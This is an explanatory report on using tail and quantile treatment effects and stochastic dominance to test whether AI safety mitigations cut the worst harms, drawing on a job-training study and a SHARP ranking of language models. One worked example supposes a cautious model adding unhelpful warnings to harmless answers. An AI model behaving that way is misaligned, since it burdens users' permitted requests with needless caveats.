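# Whether tail treatment effects can show that a safety mitigation cuts the worst harms from AI outputs

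## Average effects, tail effects and stochastic dominance

A safety mitigation is any change to an AI system meant to reduce the harm its outputs do, such as further training, a filter on answers, a system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message) or a rule that sends sensitive requests to a different model. Developers commonly test a mitigation by giving each output a harm score, higher for worse, and comparing the average score with and without the mitigation. The scores usually come from an automated judge, which is a classifier or a second language model.

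When nearly all outputs are harmless and a handful are very bad, a mitigation can make the worst outputs rarer or milder while barely changing the average. Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, a framework for scoring social harms, note that safety evaluations of language models still rely mostly on mean scores. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, point out that a common method of safety training limits only the expected harm of a model's answers, which leaves the worst answers unconstrained.

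Economists have faced this problem for longer. Ciaccio (2025), in *Distributional Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, imagines two policies that raise wages by the same amount on average, and expects policymakers to prefer the one that does more for the lowest-paid. Bitler, Gelbach and Hoynes (2006), in *What Mean Impacts Miss*, used data from a randomised welfare reform in Connecticut and found that effects varied widely across the distribution, as labour supply theory predicts. Econometricians now have a few measures of such effects. Whether these measures can show that a mitigation cuts the worst harms from AI outputs depends first on what each one compares.

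### The measures

Each request to an AI system has two potential outcomes: H₁, its harm score with the mitigation, and H₀, its harm score without it. A log records only one of them, because the system answered the request in only one configuration. If we randomly assign the mitigation to requests, the scores in one arm are a fair sample of H₁ and the scores in the other are a fair sample of H₀, so comparing the arms is enough for everything below. Without random assignment, the arms may differ for reasons other than the mitigation. The estimator in the job-training study was designed to handle this problem.

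The average treatment effect is the difference between the two means:

ATE = E[H₁] − E[H₀]

The quantile treatment effect compares the two distributions at one point. Write Q(u) for the score that a fraction u of outputs do not exceed, so that Q(0.95) is the 95th percentile. Then

QTE(u) = Q₁(u) − Q₀(u)

Li and Castro-Camilo (2026), in *Tail-Calibrated Estimation of Extreme Quantile Treatment Effects*, trace the quantile treatment effect to statistical work of the 1970s and recommend it as a fuller description than the average. However, a quantile is a threshold, and Kallus and Oprescu (2022) point out in *Robust and Agnostic Learning of Conditional Distributional Treatment Effects* that the effect at one quantile does not depend on what happens beyond it. If the outputs above the 95th percentile become twice as harmful, the 95th percentile does not change.

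The tail mean fills that gap. For a worst share s, say s = 0.05, it is the average score among the worst 5% of outputs, which is the same as the average of the quantiles over that stretch:

T(s) = (1/s) ∫ Q(u) du, with u running from 1 − s to 1

Finance calls this quantity conditional value at risk (CVaR) or expected shortfall. The conditional tail average treatment effect (CTATE) is the difference between the tail means of the two potential outcomes:

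CTATE(s) = T₁(s) − T₀(s)

Chen and Yen (2021), in *Estimations of the Conditional Tail Average Treatment Effect*, whose estimator the job-training study introduces, also show how it relates to the quantile effects. Both tail means are integrals over the same range of u, so their difference is the integral of the difference:

CTATE(s) = (1/s) ∫ QTE(u) du, with u again running from 1 − s to 1

The CTATE is the average of the quantile effects over the tail. Chen and Yen define these effects for people with given characteristics, such as age or schooling, but the formulas above drop that condition.

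Results from economics need a sign change before they can be applied to harm scores. Chen and Yen study earnings, where the worst outcomes are in the lower tail and a positive effect is an improvement. For harm scores, the worst outcomes are in the upper tail and a negative effect is an improvement. Setting Y = −H makes the two consistent. The worst 1% of harm scores are then the lowest 1% of Y, the lower-tail mean of Y is −T(s), and the CTATE on Y is the CTATE on harm with its sign reversed. If a mitigation lowers the worst-1% mean of harm from 90 to 40, it raises the lowest-1% mean of Y from −90 to −40. The effect is −50 on harm and +50 on Y, which is the figure an economist would report.

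### One thousand outputs in each arm

Suppose a developer scores 1,000 outputs for harm without the mitigation and 1,000 with it. Without it, 900 outputs score 1, another 90 score 10, and the other 10 score 90. With it, 900 score 1.5, another 90 score 10, and the other 10 score 40. The mean falls only from 2.70 to 2.65, so the usual comparison of means shows almost no effect.

The quantile effects are +0.5 for the lowest 90% of the distribution, zero between the 90th and 99th percentiles, and −50 in the top 1%. So the worst-1% mean falls from 90 to 40, while ordinary outputs become slightly worse. Ordinary outputs might worsen this way if a cautious model added unhelpful warnings to harmless answers and the judge penalized them. The table gives the tail means at several shares. Its last column shows a variant in which ordinary outputs score 1.6 instead of 1.5.

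| Worst share | Without mitigation | With mitigation | Variant (1.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 40 | 40 |
| 5% | 26 | 16 | 16 |
| 10% | 18 | 13 | 13 |
| 50% | 4.40 | 3.80 | 3.88 |
| 95% | 2.79 | 2.71 | 2.80 |
| 100% (the mean) | 2.70 | 2.65 | 2.74 |

The 5% row shows that the quantile effect can be zero even when outcomes further into the tail change. The 95th percentile is 10 in both arms, so the quantile effect there is zero. The CTATE over the worst 5% is −10, because one-fifth of that tail fell by 50 and the rest did not change.

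The same row shows why tied scores need care, and automated judges that score in whole numbers produce a great many ties. An analyst might compute the worst-5% mean by averaging every score at or above the 95th percentile. In the unmitigated arm that takes in all ninety of the 10s and gives 18, which is really the mean of the worst 10%. Averaging only the scores strictly above the percentile gives 90, the mean of the worst 1%. The true worst 5% consists of ten 90s and forty 10s, with a mean of 26. Kallus (2022), in *Treatment Effect Risk*, explains that the tail mean proper lies between the two shortcuts and, unlike them, changes continuously with the share. The shortcuts matter for the conclusion too: one would put the effect at −5 and the other at −50, where the CTATE is −10. Kallus and Oprescu use a formula that deals with ties automatically,

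T(s) = the minimum over b of { b + E[max(H − b, 0)] / s }

in which the best b is the percentile itself. With b = 10 the unmitigated arm gives 10 + 0.8/0.05 = 26.

### Why the mean moves so little

Split each arm into its worst share s and the rest. The overall mean is a weighted average of the two parts, and so is the average effect:

ATE = s × CTATE(s) + (1 − s) × R(s)

where R(s) is the difference between the mean scores of the remaining outputs. In the example s is 0.01 and the tail effect is −50, which contributes −0.50. The other 990 outputs go from a mean of 1.82 to one of 2.27, and that contributes +0.45. The sum is −0.05.

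The mean hides the improvement for two reasons. First, an effect on the worst 1% of outputs moves the mean by only a hundredth of its size, and an effect on the worst 0.1% by a thousandth. Second, making 900 outputs half a point worse offsets nearly the whole gain, though most readers would not notice so small a change in any single answer.

Dilution alone would often be enough to hide the tail effect in a comparison of means. If the mitigation had left ordinary outputs unchanged, the mean would have fallen from 2.70 to 2.20. But the ten outputs that score 90 make the mean very noisy. If the 1,000 outputs in each arm are random samples, the standard error of the difference in means is about 0.32. A true fall of 0.50 is then only about one and a half standard errors, which is too small to pass an ordinary significance test.

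Tail estimates are also weak because they rely on few outputs. The worst 1% of 1,000 outputs is ten outputs, and the worst 0.1% is one. Li and Castro-Camilo distinguish three cases, based on the sample size multiplied by the tail share. If this product grows large, quantile estimates behave normally. If it settles at a fixed number, they need special methods. If it shrinks towards zero, few or no observations lie in the tail, and an analyst has to extrapolate from a model of it. A developer who wants to know about the worst one in a million outputs has to extrapolate in this way with almost any test set.

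### From one tail to all of them

A CTATE is calculated for one share, which someone has to choose. Stochastic dominance removes that choice by requiring improvement, or at least no deterioration, at every share.

First-order dominance requires that the mitigated distribution have no higher harm at any quantile (QTE(u) ≤ 0 for every u). The example fails this test because the ordinary outputs now score 1.5 instead of 1. Second-order dominance requires that no tail mean be higher (CTATE(s) ≤ 0 for every share s from the smallest up to 100%). First-order dominance implies second-order dominance, since an average of effects that are all zero or negative is also zero or negative. The example passes the second-order test. The mitigation lowers the total harm of the worst k outputs by 500 for k between 10 and 100. The reduction then shrinks by half a point with each further output, but is still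 50 when k reaches 1,000. Chen and Yen recommend looking at the CTATE at all levels in this situation, where quantile effects point in different directions and neither distribution first-order dominates the other.

Textbooks often define second-order dominance using areas under cumulative distribution functions. The quantile version, which makes tail means the natural test, comes from Ogryczak and Ruszczyński's *Dual Stochastic Dominance and Related Mean-Risk Models*. For losses, where more is worse, actuaries call it increasing convex order or stop-loss order (Guan, Huang and Wang, 2024, *A new characterization of second-order stochastic dominance*). In some papers, the distribution with the higher costs is the one that "dominates". Chittepu and colleagues, for example, train a model aiming for the old model's costs to dominate the new one's. In the rest of this report, the dominating distribution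 is the safer one.

Dominance implies agreement among evaluators who weigh harms differently. Suppose each evaluator converts every harm score into a penalty before averaging. For a risk-averse evaluator, the penalty rises with harm and never rises less steeply as harm grows, so going from 80 to 90 adds at least as much penalty as going from 0 to 10. Second-order dominance holds exactly when every evaluator of this kind finds the mitigated system at least as good. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2023) relies on the same property to compare models. First-order dominance requires agreement among a wider group, which includes everyone whose penalty never falls as harm rises, even people who regard a 40 as no better than a 90.

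Any penalty that rises ever more steeply with harm is a sum of simpler penalties, each of which counts only the harm above some threshold. So if the mitigation doesn't raise the expected excess over any threshold, it can't raise the expected value of any such penalty. This condition is equivalent to the mitigation not raising the tail mean at any share. Guan and colleagues add a characterisation that is easy to apply by hand. The mitigated distribution dominates if, among the mitigated outputs at or above each score level, removing the mitigation would add zero or more to the score on average. Here, removing it would add 50 to each of the ten worst outputs, add nothing to the next ninety and subtract 0.5 from each of the rest. The averages at the three score levels are 50, 5 and 0.05, so the mitigated distribution dominates.

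### A better tail without dominance

In the variant where ordinary outputs score 1.6, the worst 1% still improves from 90 to 40. But the mean rises from 2.70 to 2.74, and because the mean is the tail mean at a share of 100%, second-order dominance fails. "The tail is better" and "dominance holds" are therefore different claims, and evidence for one is not enough to establish the other.

The mitigation can still be preferable even though dominance fails. It fails only for shares above about 93%, and only evaluators who care almost exclusively about the mean would object to the mitigation. An evaluator who squares the scores before averaging compares 90.9 with 27.3 and strongly prefers the mitigation. Even raising scores to the power 1.05 is enough to favour it. Nitsure and colleagues measure such near misses with a "violation ratio", which squares the gaps between the two curves of accumulated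 tail harm and calculates the share of the total that lies on the wrong side. The ratio runs from 0 for full dominance to 1 for dominance in the opposite direction, and for the variant it is about 0.0004. Squaring makes small violations look smaller, but this one would be small without it too.

Dominance can also fail inside the tail, which is more worrying. Suppose the ordinary outputs stay at 1, the ten worst fall from 90 to 40 as before, and the ninety middling outputs rise from 10 to 20. The worst-5% mean still improves, from 26 to 24, but the worst-10% mean worsens from 18 to 22. A developer could accurately report the 5% figure alone, and one free to choose the share after seeing the data could pick whichever result was more favourable. Even one output can rule out dominance. If the mitigated arm contains a single score of 95, its worst output is worse than any in the other arm, so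 it cannot dominate, however much the other scores improve.

For a developer that wants to prevent severe harm, the CTATE at a tail share fixed in advance seems more useful than stochastic dominance, as long as the developer also reports the effect on the remaining outputs. Dominance is harder to show, but it is worth showing when people with different attitudes to risk must accept the same decision.

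Both claims depend partly on whether the judge spaces mild and severe harms sensibly. An average over the tail is meaningful only if the size of the gap between 40 and 90 is meaningful, and a judge's scores have no natural unit. Abhishek and colleagues treat their scores as reliable for ordering and comparison, but do not call them calibrated measures of harm. Relabelling the scores without changing their order preserves first-order dominance but can break second-order dominance. If the developer in the original example took logarithms of the scores, which compresses the top of the scale, the mean would go from 0.25 to 0.61 and second-order dominance would fail, even though the outputs were the same.

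### Distributions and individual outputs

The CTATE compares the worst 1% of one distribution with the worst 1% of another, but the two groups may come from different requests. The ten outputs that score 40 in the mitigated arm may answer the requests whose outputs scored 90 without the mitigation, or ten different requests whose outputs were harmless without it.

Economists call this the question of rank invariance. A quantile effect describes what happened to particular people only if the treatment leaves everyone's rank unchanged, and Ciaccio notes that data are often inconsistent with that assumption. Dominance comparisons don't need it because they are anonymous, meaning that they rank distributions regardless of who occupies which position.

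Kallus shows how much harm to individuals an anonymous comparison can miss. Suppose both potential outcomes follow the same bell curve, so that the average effect, every quantile effect and every CTATE are zero. The average effect on the worst-affected tenth of individuals depends entirely on how each individual's two outcomes are related. If the outcomes are perfectly correlated, nobody is affected. If they are unrelated, the worst-affected tenth lose about 2.5 standard deviations on average, and if one is the mirror image of the other, they lose 3.5. Data from the two arms look identical in all three cases. Some individuals can lose even when the treated distribution is better at every quantile. More sophisticated statistical methods can't recover the individual effects in general. Tao, Zhou and Yang (2026), in *Impossibility of Distribution-Free Predictive Inference for Individual Treatment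 Effects*, prove that if a method guarantees, under only the standard assumptions, that its ranges will contain individual effects at a set rate, those ranges must have infinite expected length.

Economists disagree about whether this matters. Kallus quotes the econometricians Guido Imbens and Jeffrey Wooldridge, who hold that a policymaker should choose between the distributions, regardless of where each person ends up in them. Kallus objects that this treats the choice as one between lotteries and ignores the people whom the change harms. For AI outputs, the answer probably depends on who bears the harm. If the worst outputs are instructions that endanger third parties, fewer and milder ones are an improvement regardless of which requests produced them. If they are cruel or dangerous replies to users, it also matters whether the mitigation moves harm from one group of users to another,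 which no CTATE will reveal. Testers can at least send the same prompts to both versions of a model and see which replies improve, an option economists do not have with people.

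## A job-training programme: the study behind the estimator

From 1983, the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) funded a large public training programme in the United States. Its largest part, Title II, trained economically disadvantaged adults. A study covered 11,204 people (6,102 women and 5,102 men) who applied between 1987 and 1989. The programme offered its services to about two-thirds of them, chosen at random. The outcome was each person's earnings over 30 months.

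Abadie, Angrist and Imbens (2002), in *Instrumental Variables Estimates of the Effect of Subsidized Training on the Quantiles*, had already used these data to estimate the effect of training at single quantiles. For women, they found the largest proportional gains at low quantiles. Chen and Yen instead estimated the effect on tail means. The tail here is the lowest earners, so a positive effect is an improvement.

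### Why enrolment is confounded

The programme offered training at random, but people could decline. About 62% of the men and about two-thirds of the women who received an offer enrolled. Between 1% and 2% of people without an offer got training anyway.

Those who enrolled differed from those who did not. Among women, 75% of trainees had finished high school or held an equivalent diploma, against 70% of the others. For men the figures were 71% and 68%. An analyst can adjust for schooling because the data include it, but probably not for motivation or health. *Estimation of Complier Expected Shortfall Treatment Effects with a Binary Instrumental Variable* (Wei, Tan and He, 2023), which analyses the same data, repeats two explanations for the differences from the 2002 study. Applicants may have selected themselves, and programme staff may have tried to keep out men with low earnings potential.

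The second explanation is a particular problem for a study of the tail. If staff turn away the men with the worst prospects, the lowest earners end up in the untrained group. Training then appears to raise the bottom of the earnings distribution even if it has no effect.

Comparing everyone who got an offer with everyone who did not avoids the problem, because only chance determined who got one. This comparison estimates the effect of the offer. EGAP's methods guide, *10 Types of Treatment Effect You Should Know About*, distinguishes that from the effect of the treatment on people who take it up. Over a third of the people with an offer never trained, so the effect of the offer is a diluted version of the effect of training.

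### The offer as an instrument

An instrument is a source of variation that affects the outcome only by changing who gets the treatment. The random offer is a natural candidate. Economists sort people by what they would do with and without an offer. Compliers enrol only if they get an offer, always-takers enrol either way, never-takers stay out either way, and defiers enrol only if they do not get an offer.

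The method needs four assumptions. The offer of training must be as good as random, at least among people with the same recorded characteristics. It must affect earnings only through training. Some people must get an offer and others not, and the offer must make enrolment more likely. Finally, there must be no defiers, people who would enrol only if they didn't get an offer.

Nobody can tell which type a particular person is, because each person either got an offer or did not, but the share of each type can be estimated. Without defiers, anyone who enrolled without an offer is an always-taker, and anyone who declined an offer is a never-taker. Because offers were assigned at random, each type should make up about the same share of both arms. About 1% of men are therefore always-takers and 38% never-takers, which leaves 61% compliers. Wei and colleagues put the share of compliers among women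 at 64%.

Among compliers, enrolment is the same thing as the offer, so it is random. This is why, as *Bridging Methodologies* (2024), a review of Angrist and Imbens' work on causal inference, explains, comparing enrolled with unenrolled people has a causal meaning within this group. The remaining difficulty is that compliers are mixed in with the other types. The economist Alberto Abadie's solution was to weight each person. Write V = 1 for an offer, D = 1 for enrolment and π for the probability of an offer. The weight is

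κ = 1 − D(1 − V)/(1 − π) − (1 − D)V/π

With π = 2/3 the weights take these values:

| | Enrolled | Did not enrol |
|---|---|---|
| Offer | 1 (compliers and always-takers) | −0.5 (never-takers) |
| No offer | −2 (always-takers) | 1 (compliers and never-takers) |

The negative weights cancel the always-takers and never-takers. Twice as many people got an offer as did not, so each always-taker visible in the bottom row stands for two hidden among the enrolled people with an offer, and a weight of −2 cancels those two. Each visible never-taker stands for half a hidden one, so their weight is −1/2. On average, only the compliers remain, so any average computed with these weights is an average over compliers.

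Negative weights can turn a well-behaved minimisation problem into one with several false solutions. Abadie and colleagues therefore replaced each weight with its expected value given the person's earnings, enrolment and characteristics. This is the probability that such a person is a complier, so it lies between 0 and 1. The analyst has to estimate it first, and the estimate can fall outside that range, so Wei and colleagues cut theirs off at both ends.

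### A loss for the quantile and the tail mean together

Once the weights are calculated, the next step is to fit a regression for the tail mean. Ordinary regression finds a mean by minimising squared errors, and quantile regression finds a quantile by minimising absolute errors that count more on one side than on the other. There is no loss function that can be minimised in this way to find the tail mean alone.

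The harm scores from the previous section show why. Suppose one set has 1,000 outputs that all score 18, and a second has ten 90s, ninety 10s and nine hundred 1s. The worst-10% mean is 18 in both. If a loss function's average were always smallest at the worst-10% mean, it would be smallest at 18 for each set. It would then also be smallest at 18 for the pooled sets, because the average loss in the pool is the average of the two sets' losses. But the worst 10% of the pooled outputs are ten 90s and a hundred and ninety 18s, with a mean of 21.6, so no loss function can give the right answer for both sets and the pool.

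The statisticians Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel found a way round this in 2016. A loss function can identify the tail mean if it identifies the quantile at the same time. Chen and Yen use this family of joint losses. For a lowest share s, a candidate quantile q and a candidate tail mean e, define an adjusted outcome

M(q) = q − max(q − Y, 0)/s

One simple member of the family is then

L(q, e) = exp(e) × (e − 1 − M(q))

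For a fixed q, the average loss is smallest when e equals the mean of M(q). For a fixed e, it is smallest when q is the quantile, because that makes the mean of M(q) as large as possible. This maximum is the tail mean. The result is the lower-tail version of the formula for T(s) in the previous section.

In the regression, q and e both depend on enrolment and personal characteristics, and the complier weights multiply each person's loss. The coefficient on enrolment in the equation for e is the CTATE for compliers. The quantile step now depends on the tail means, because the factor exp(e) differs from person to person. Chen and Yen's algorithm therefore updates the two sets of coefficients in turn, holding one fixed while updating the other, until the estimates converge.

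Wei and colleagues object that the joint loss is not convex, so an algorithm can stop at a local minimum instead of the lowest point. They tested four versions of the joint method on 1,000 simulated samples of 3,000 people, starting each search at a random distance from a sensible answer. For the lower-half mean, the variance of the estimates was between 0.4 and 4.5, compared with 0.007 for their own method. But the joint method's 95% confidence intervals contained the truth 91 to 94% of the time, which suggests that most searches ended in the right place and a few ended very far from it. The random starts were also widely scattered, with a standard deviation of 1 when the true effect was only about 0.54. An analyst who starts from a reasonable first estimate and tries several others would have this problem less often.

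Their own method first estimates the quantile with a weighted quantile regression, then computes M(q) for each person and runs a weighted least-squares regression on the result. Both steps are convex problems that standard software can solve. Small errors in the first step have little effect on the second, because the mean of M(q) is at its maximum at the true quantile, and a smooth function is almost flat near its maximum. This version looks like the safer choice for a new application.

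### The simulations

Chen and Yen tested their estimator on simulated samples of 500 and 3,000 observations, with and without confounding. When confounding was present, an estimator that ignored it had a lower variance than theirs but a large bias.

In Wei and colleagues' simulations, where two-thirds of the people are compliers, the biased estimate's lower variance makes it look more trustworthy, and more data make the problem worse. The figures below are for the mean of the lower half, where the true effect is about 0.54.

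| Observations | Method | Bias | Variance | 95% intervals that contain the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | With instrument | −0.03 | 0.039 | 95% |
| 500 | Ignoring confounding | −0.20 | 0.024 | 72% |
| 3,000 | With instrument | −0.02 | 0.007 | 94% |
| 3,000 | Ignoring confounding | −0.21 | 0.004 | 8% |

With six times as many observations, the bias stays the same and the intervals narrow around the wrong value. AI developers hold logs of millions of conversations, so an analysis like this would give them very narrow intervals that don't account for the bias.

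### What training did for the lowest earners

Chen and Yen estimated the tail effects of training at levels from the 10th to the 90th percentile, first treating enrolment as random and then using the offer of training as an instrument for enrolment. For men, the first analysis indicated second-order dominance, meaning that training seemed to raise the tail mean at every level. That evidence disappeared when they used the instrument. For women, both analyses indicated dominance.

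Wei and colleagues' two-step estimates show the size of the difference. The table gives the effect of training on 30-month earnings in dollars, with standard errors in brackets.

| Group | Lowest share | With instrument | Enrolment treated as random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 25% | 383 (408) | 1,502 (211) |
| Men | 50% | 921 (617) | 2,984 (358) |
| Women | 25% | 633 (187) | 792 (129) |
| Women | 50% | 1,086 (323) | 1,633 (221) |

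For men, ignoring the confounding makes the estimated effect on the lowest quarter about four times as large and halves its standard error. The resulting estimate, $1,502 with a standard error of $211, would be statistically significant by any ordinary test, but the corrected estimate is less than one standard error from zero.

The corrected effect on the lower-earning half of the men is $921, with a 95% confidence interval from about −$290 to $2,130, so the data are compatible with both a useful gain and a small loss. They don't show that training failed the lowest-earning men. Dominance "disappears" for men in the sense that the evidence no longer supports it, though a larger study might have.

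For women, the tail means show differences that a single quantile effect misses. The effect at the median is $1,760, but the average effect is $1,086 over the lower half and $633 over the lowest quarter. Since each tail effect is an average of quantile effects, the last two figures imply an average gain of about $1,540 between the 25th and 50th percentiles. Using the median effect to estimate the poorest women's gain would have overstated it nearly threefold. Their proportional gain may still have been large, because they earned so little to begin with.

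### A random offer of an optional safety setting

Suppose a chatbot developer builds a cautious mode that users can switch on, and shows the option to a random half of them. The other users can't turn it on. Like the training study, this setup has a random offer, a free choice about whether to accept it, and an outcome with a tail that matters.

Suppose each arm has 1,000 users with one scored output each. Without the mode, the scores in each arm are ten 90s, ninety 10s and nine hundred 1s, as in the earlier example. In the arm that is offered the mode, 600 users switch it on and 400 do not. People who want dangerous answers are unlikely to choose a cautious mode, so suppose eight of the ten severe outputs go to the 400 who leave it off. For the 600 who switch it on, the mode lowers severe scores from 90 to 40 and changes nothing else.

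The developer can find the compliers' scores without the mode by subtraction. The arm without the option has ten severe outputs. The refusers in the other arm have eight, and the arm without the option should contain about as many refusers with about as many severe outputs, which leaves two for the compliers. The same subtraction gives the compliers 54 outputs that score 10 and 544 that score 1. The developer can now compare the worst 1% in three ways.

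| Comparison | Without the mode | With the mode | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliers only | 36.7 | 20 | −16.7 |
| All users, by whether they saw the option | 90 | 80 | −10 |
| Users who switched it on, against all others | 90 | 20 | −70 |

A developer would get the last row by sorting the log by whether the mode was on. This comparison exaggerates the effect on compliers more than fourfold, because nearly all the users who attract severe outputs are in the group without the mode. The instrument corrects this bias, as it did for men in the training study.

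But the corrected figure describes only the people who accept the mode, and they received two of the ten severe outputs. Nobody can get the mode without seeing the option, so there are no always-takers, and Wei and colleagues show that the complier effect is then the effect on everyone who uses the treatment. So −16.7 is a fair description of what the mode did for people who chose it, but a poor guide to how safe the whole service is.

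The second row gives the effect that matters for deciding whether to show the option to everyone, and estimating it requires no instrument. For means, the effect of an offer is always the complier effect multiplied by the share of compliers. This can be far from true for tail means, because the threshold for the worst outputs overall differs from the threshold for compliers' worst outputs. Showing the option leaves the mean of the worst 0.5% of all outputs unchanged, since the five worst outputs still score 90, but it lowers the mean of the worst 0.5% of compliers' outputs from 63 to 30.

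None of the three rows shows what would happen if the developer switched the mode on for everyone. That depends on how the mode would affect the refusers, whom the experiment never observes with it on. *Counterfactual Probabilities* (2013) derives limits on the average effect in a whole population under partial compliance, without assuming a particular link between compliance and response. The same reasoning applies to the tail. If scores run from 0 to 100, the refusers' outputs under a compulsory mode could all score 0 or all score 100, so the effect on the worst 1% could be anything from −74 to +10, and even its sign is unknown. A developer that wants to measure the effect of a compulsory setting should assign it at random and not let users opt out.

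The assumption that the offer works only through the treatment also needs more care here than in the training study. A message advertising a cautious mode may lead some users to test the chatbot's limits or word their requests differently, whether or not they switch it on. *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning* (2026) similarly uses random assignment as an instrument for whether officials followed a machine-learning system's recommendations, and has to argue that the assignment did not change medicine consumption in any other way. A developer could partly check the assumption for the chatbot by showing some users the message without the option.

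The estimate is also noisy, because it rests on the difference between ten severe outputs in one arm and eight among the refusers in the other. If severe outputs occur independently, that difference has a standard deviation of about 4, so the developer could easily estimate a negative number of severe outputs among compliers. With a hundred times as many users, the counts would be about 1,000 and 800, and the difference of 200 would have a standard deviation of about 42. Few users may accept an optional setting, which would make the estimate noisier. If 10,000 users see the option and 5% accept, the worst 1% of compliers' outputs is five outputs.

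### Covariates, tied scores and the ends of the distribution

Because Chen and Yen define the tail among people with the same characteristics, a woman counts as a low earner if she earns little compared with women of similar age, schooling and work history, even if she earns more than most of the sample. This definition may suit a study of wages, but for AI outputs it can miss some of the most harmful answers. Suppose a chatbot gets 900 requests about cooking and 100 about self-harm, and the analyst controls for topic. The worst 1% then consists of nine answers about cooking and one about self-harm, though the ten most harmful answers overall may all be about self-harm.

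According to the literature review in *On Efficient Estimation of Distributional Treatment Effects under Covariate-Adaptive Randomization* (2025), most work on distributional effects has this feature, with a few recent exceptions for randomised experiments. When the developer makes the offer entirely at random, an analyst can avoid this by leaving out the covariates, as in the subtraction above, which gave the score distribution of all compliers' outputs together. Covariates are necessary when the chance of treatment depends on the request, as it usually does in ordinary logs.

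Ties cause a different problem, because the theory assumes a continuous outcome and automated judges often give only a few whole-number scores. With ties, the formula with M(q) still gives the right tail mean if q is exactly the quantile, but it no longer protects against small errors in q. In the arm without the mode, the worst-5% mean is 26, with a threshold of 10. The formula gives 26.8 if the threshold is set at 11 and 27 if it is set at 9. The curve has a sharp corner at the quantile, where it would be flat for a continuous outcome, so most of the error in q passes into the tail mean. A regression that fits a smooth threshold across many kinds of request will often place it between two whole scores. The usual standard errors also depend on a smooth density near the quantile, which whole-number scores lack.

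When a judge scores outputs on a five-point scale, it is simpler to compare the share of outputs at or above each score, or to compute tail means directly from those shares. Resampling whole users then gives an estimate of uncertainty that accounts for several outputs coming from the same person. This complication did not arise in the training study, which had one earnings figure per applicant.

The range of levels also matters. Chen and Yen's grid runs from the lowest 10% to the lowest 90%. In terms of harm, its most extreme point is the worst tenth of outputs, which for most deployed systems would include many harmless ones. A mitigation could make the worst 1% more severe and still pass if it improved the rest of the worst tenth enough. The grid also leaves out the mean, which is the 100% level. The variant in the previous section in which ordinary outputs rose to 1.6 violates second-order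 dominance only for shares above about 93%, so it would pass at every level from 10% to 90%.

An ordinary instrumental-variable estimate gives the mean effect, but effects in the far tail are harder to estimate. *Extreme Quantile Treatment Effects under Endogeneity* (2024) extends quantile effects for compliers to extreme percentiles, and Miao, Chen and Li estimate a tail-mean effect with extreme value statistics, which extrapolate beyond the bulk of the data.

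### The later version, and uses since

The word "local" in the title of the published version, *Estimation of the Local Conditional Tail Average Treatment Effect* (Chen and Yen, 2025), means that the effect applies to compliers. Chen and Yen call this quantity the local CTATE and state that the framework allows for two-sided noncompliance, meaning always-takers as well as never-takers. The published version keeps the joint loss and the application to job training.

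Nobody seems to have applied the estimator to AI outputs. By February 2026 the economics index IDEAS listed two works citing Chen and Yen's *Estimations of the Local Conditional Tail Average Treatment Effect*, the working paper behind the published article: Wei and colleagues' paper and one about regressions for time series. Research on AI has used instruments and studied rare harms separately. The study of essential medicines uses random assignment as an instrument but estimates an average effect. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates how likely a model is to produce rare harmful outputs, and *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) trains models to avoid them. Neither has to account for users who choose their own treatment. In most AI evaluations the tester decides which model answers which prompt, so there is no user choice to correct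 for.

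## Ranking language models by their worst answers

When a tester sends the same prompts to several models, the difference between two models' tail means is the CTATE of replacing one model with the other. A developer makes this replacement when routing sensitive requests to a safer model. The main difficulties are the harm scores and the small number of bad answers in a test set.

### How SHARP scores an answer

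Abhishek and colleagues made such a comparison when they introduced SHARP in January 2026. They sent 901 prompts on socially sensitive subjects to eleven models from 2024 and 2025. Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) judged every answer without being told which model had written it.

The judges answered yes-or-no questions and rated severity from 1 to 10. Abhishek and colleagues turned these responses into four scores between 0 and 1, for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and epistemic unreliability (roughly, whether an answer is factually unsound). They combined the three judges with a formula that lies between the average and the maximum, so one alarmed judge counts for more than in a plain average. The four scores b, f, e and k then give one harm score:

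H = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − f)(1 − e)(1 − k)

If the four scores were probabilities of independent failures, H would be the chance of at least one failure. Abhishek and colleagues do not claim that it is a real probability. The worst answers nearly all have an H close to 1, so they stretch the top of the scale with a logarithm:

L = −log(1 − H)

An H of 0.9 becomes an L of 2.3, 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.999 becomes 6.9. The main result for each model is the mean of L over its worst 5% of prompts (about 45), and a lower mean indicates a safer model.

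| Model | Mean of L | Worst-5% mean of L | 95% interval for the worst-5% mean | Worst-5% mean of H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.69 | 1.31 to 2.00 | 0.772 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.50 | 3.15 to 3.83 | 0.962 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.78 | 3.30 to 4.25 | 0.965 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.560 | 3.87 | 3.48 to 4.27 | 0.971 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.589 | 3.90 | 3.34 to 4.67 | 0.967 |
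| GPT-4o | 0.748 | 4.52 | 4.07 to 4.94 | 0.984 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.209 | 5.29 | 4.95 to 5.61 | 0.994 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1.296 | 5.73 | 5.11 to 6.49 | 0.994 |
| Mistral Large | 1.322 | 5.99 | 5.28 to 6.88 | 0.995 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.968 | 7.93 | 6.65 to 9.33 | 0.998 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.40 | 6.89 to 10.17 | 0.998 |

### Whether the averages hid the tail

The figures in Abhishek and colleagues' paper do not support their conclusion that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail. Every pair of models whose tail means differ by a factor of two also has means that differ by a factor of at least 2.8. From the safest model to the riskiest, the mean rises almost fourteenfold, while the tail mean rises only fivefold. Ranking the models by mean or by tail mean gives the same order, except that two neighbours swap places, and the rank correlation is 0.99.

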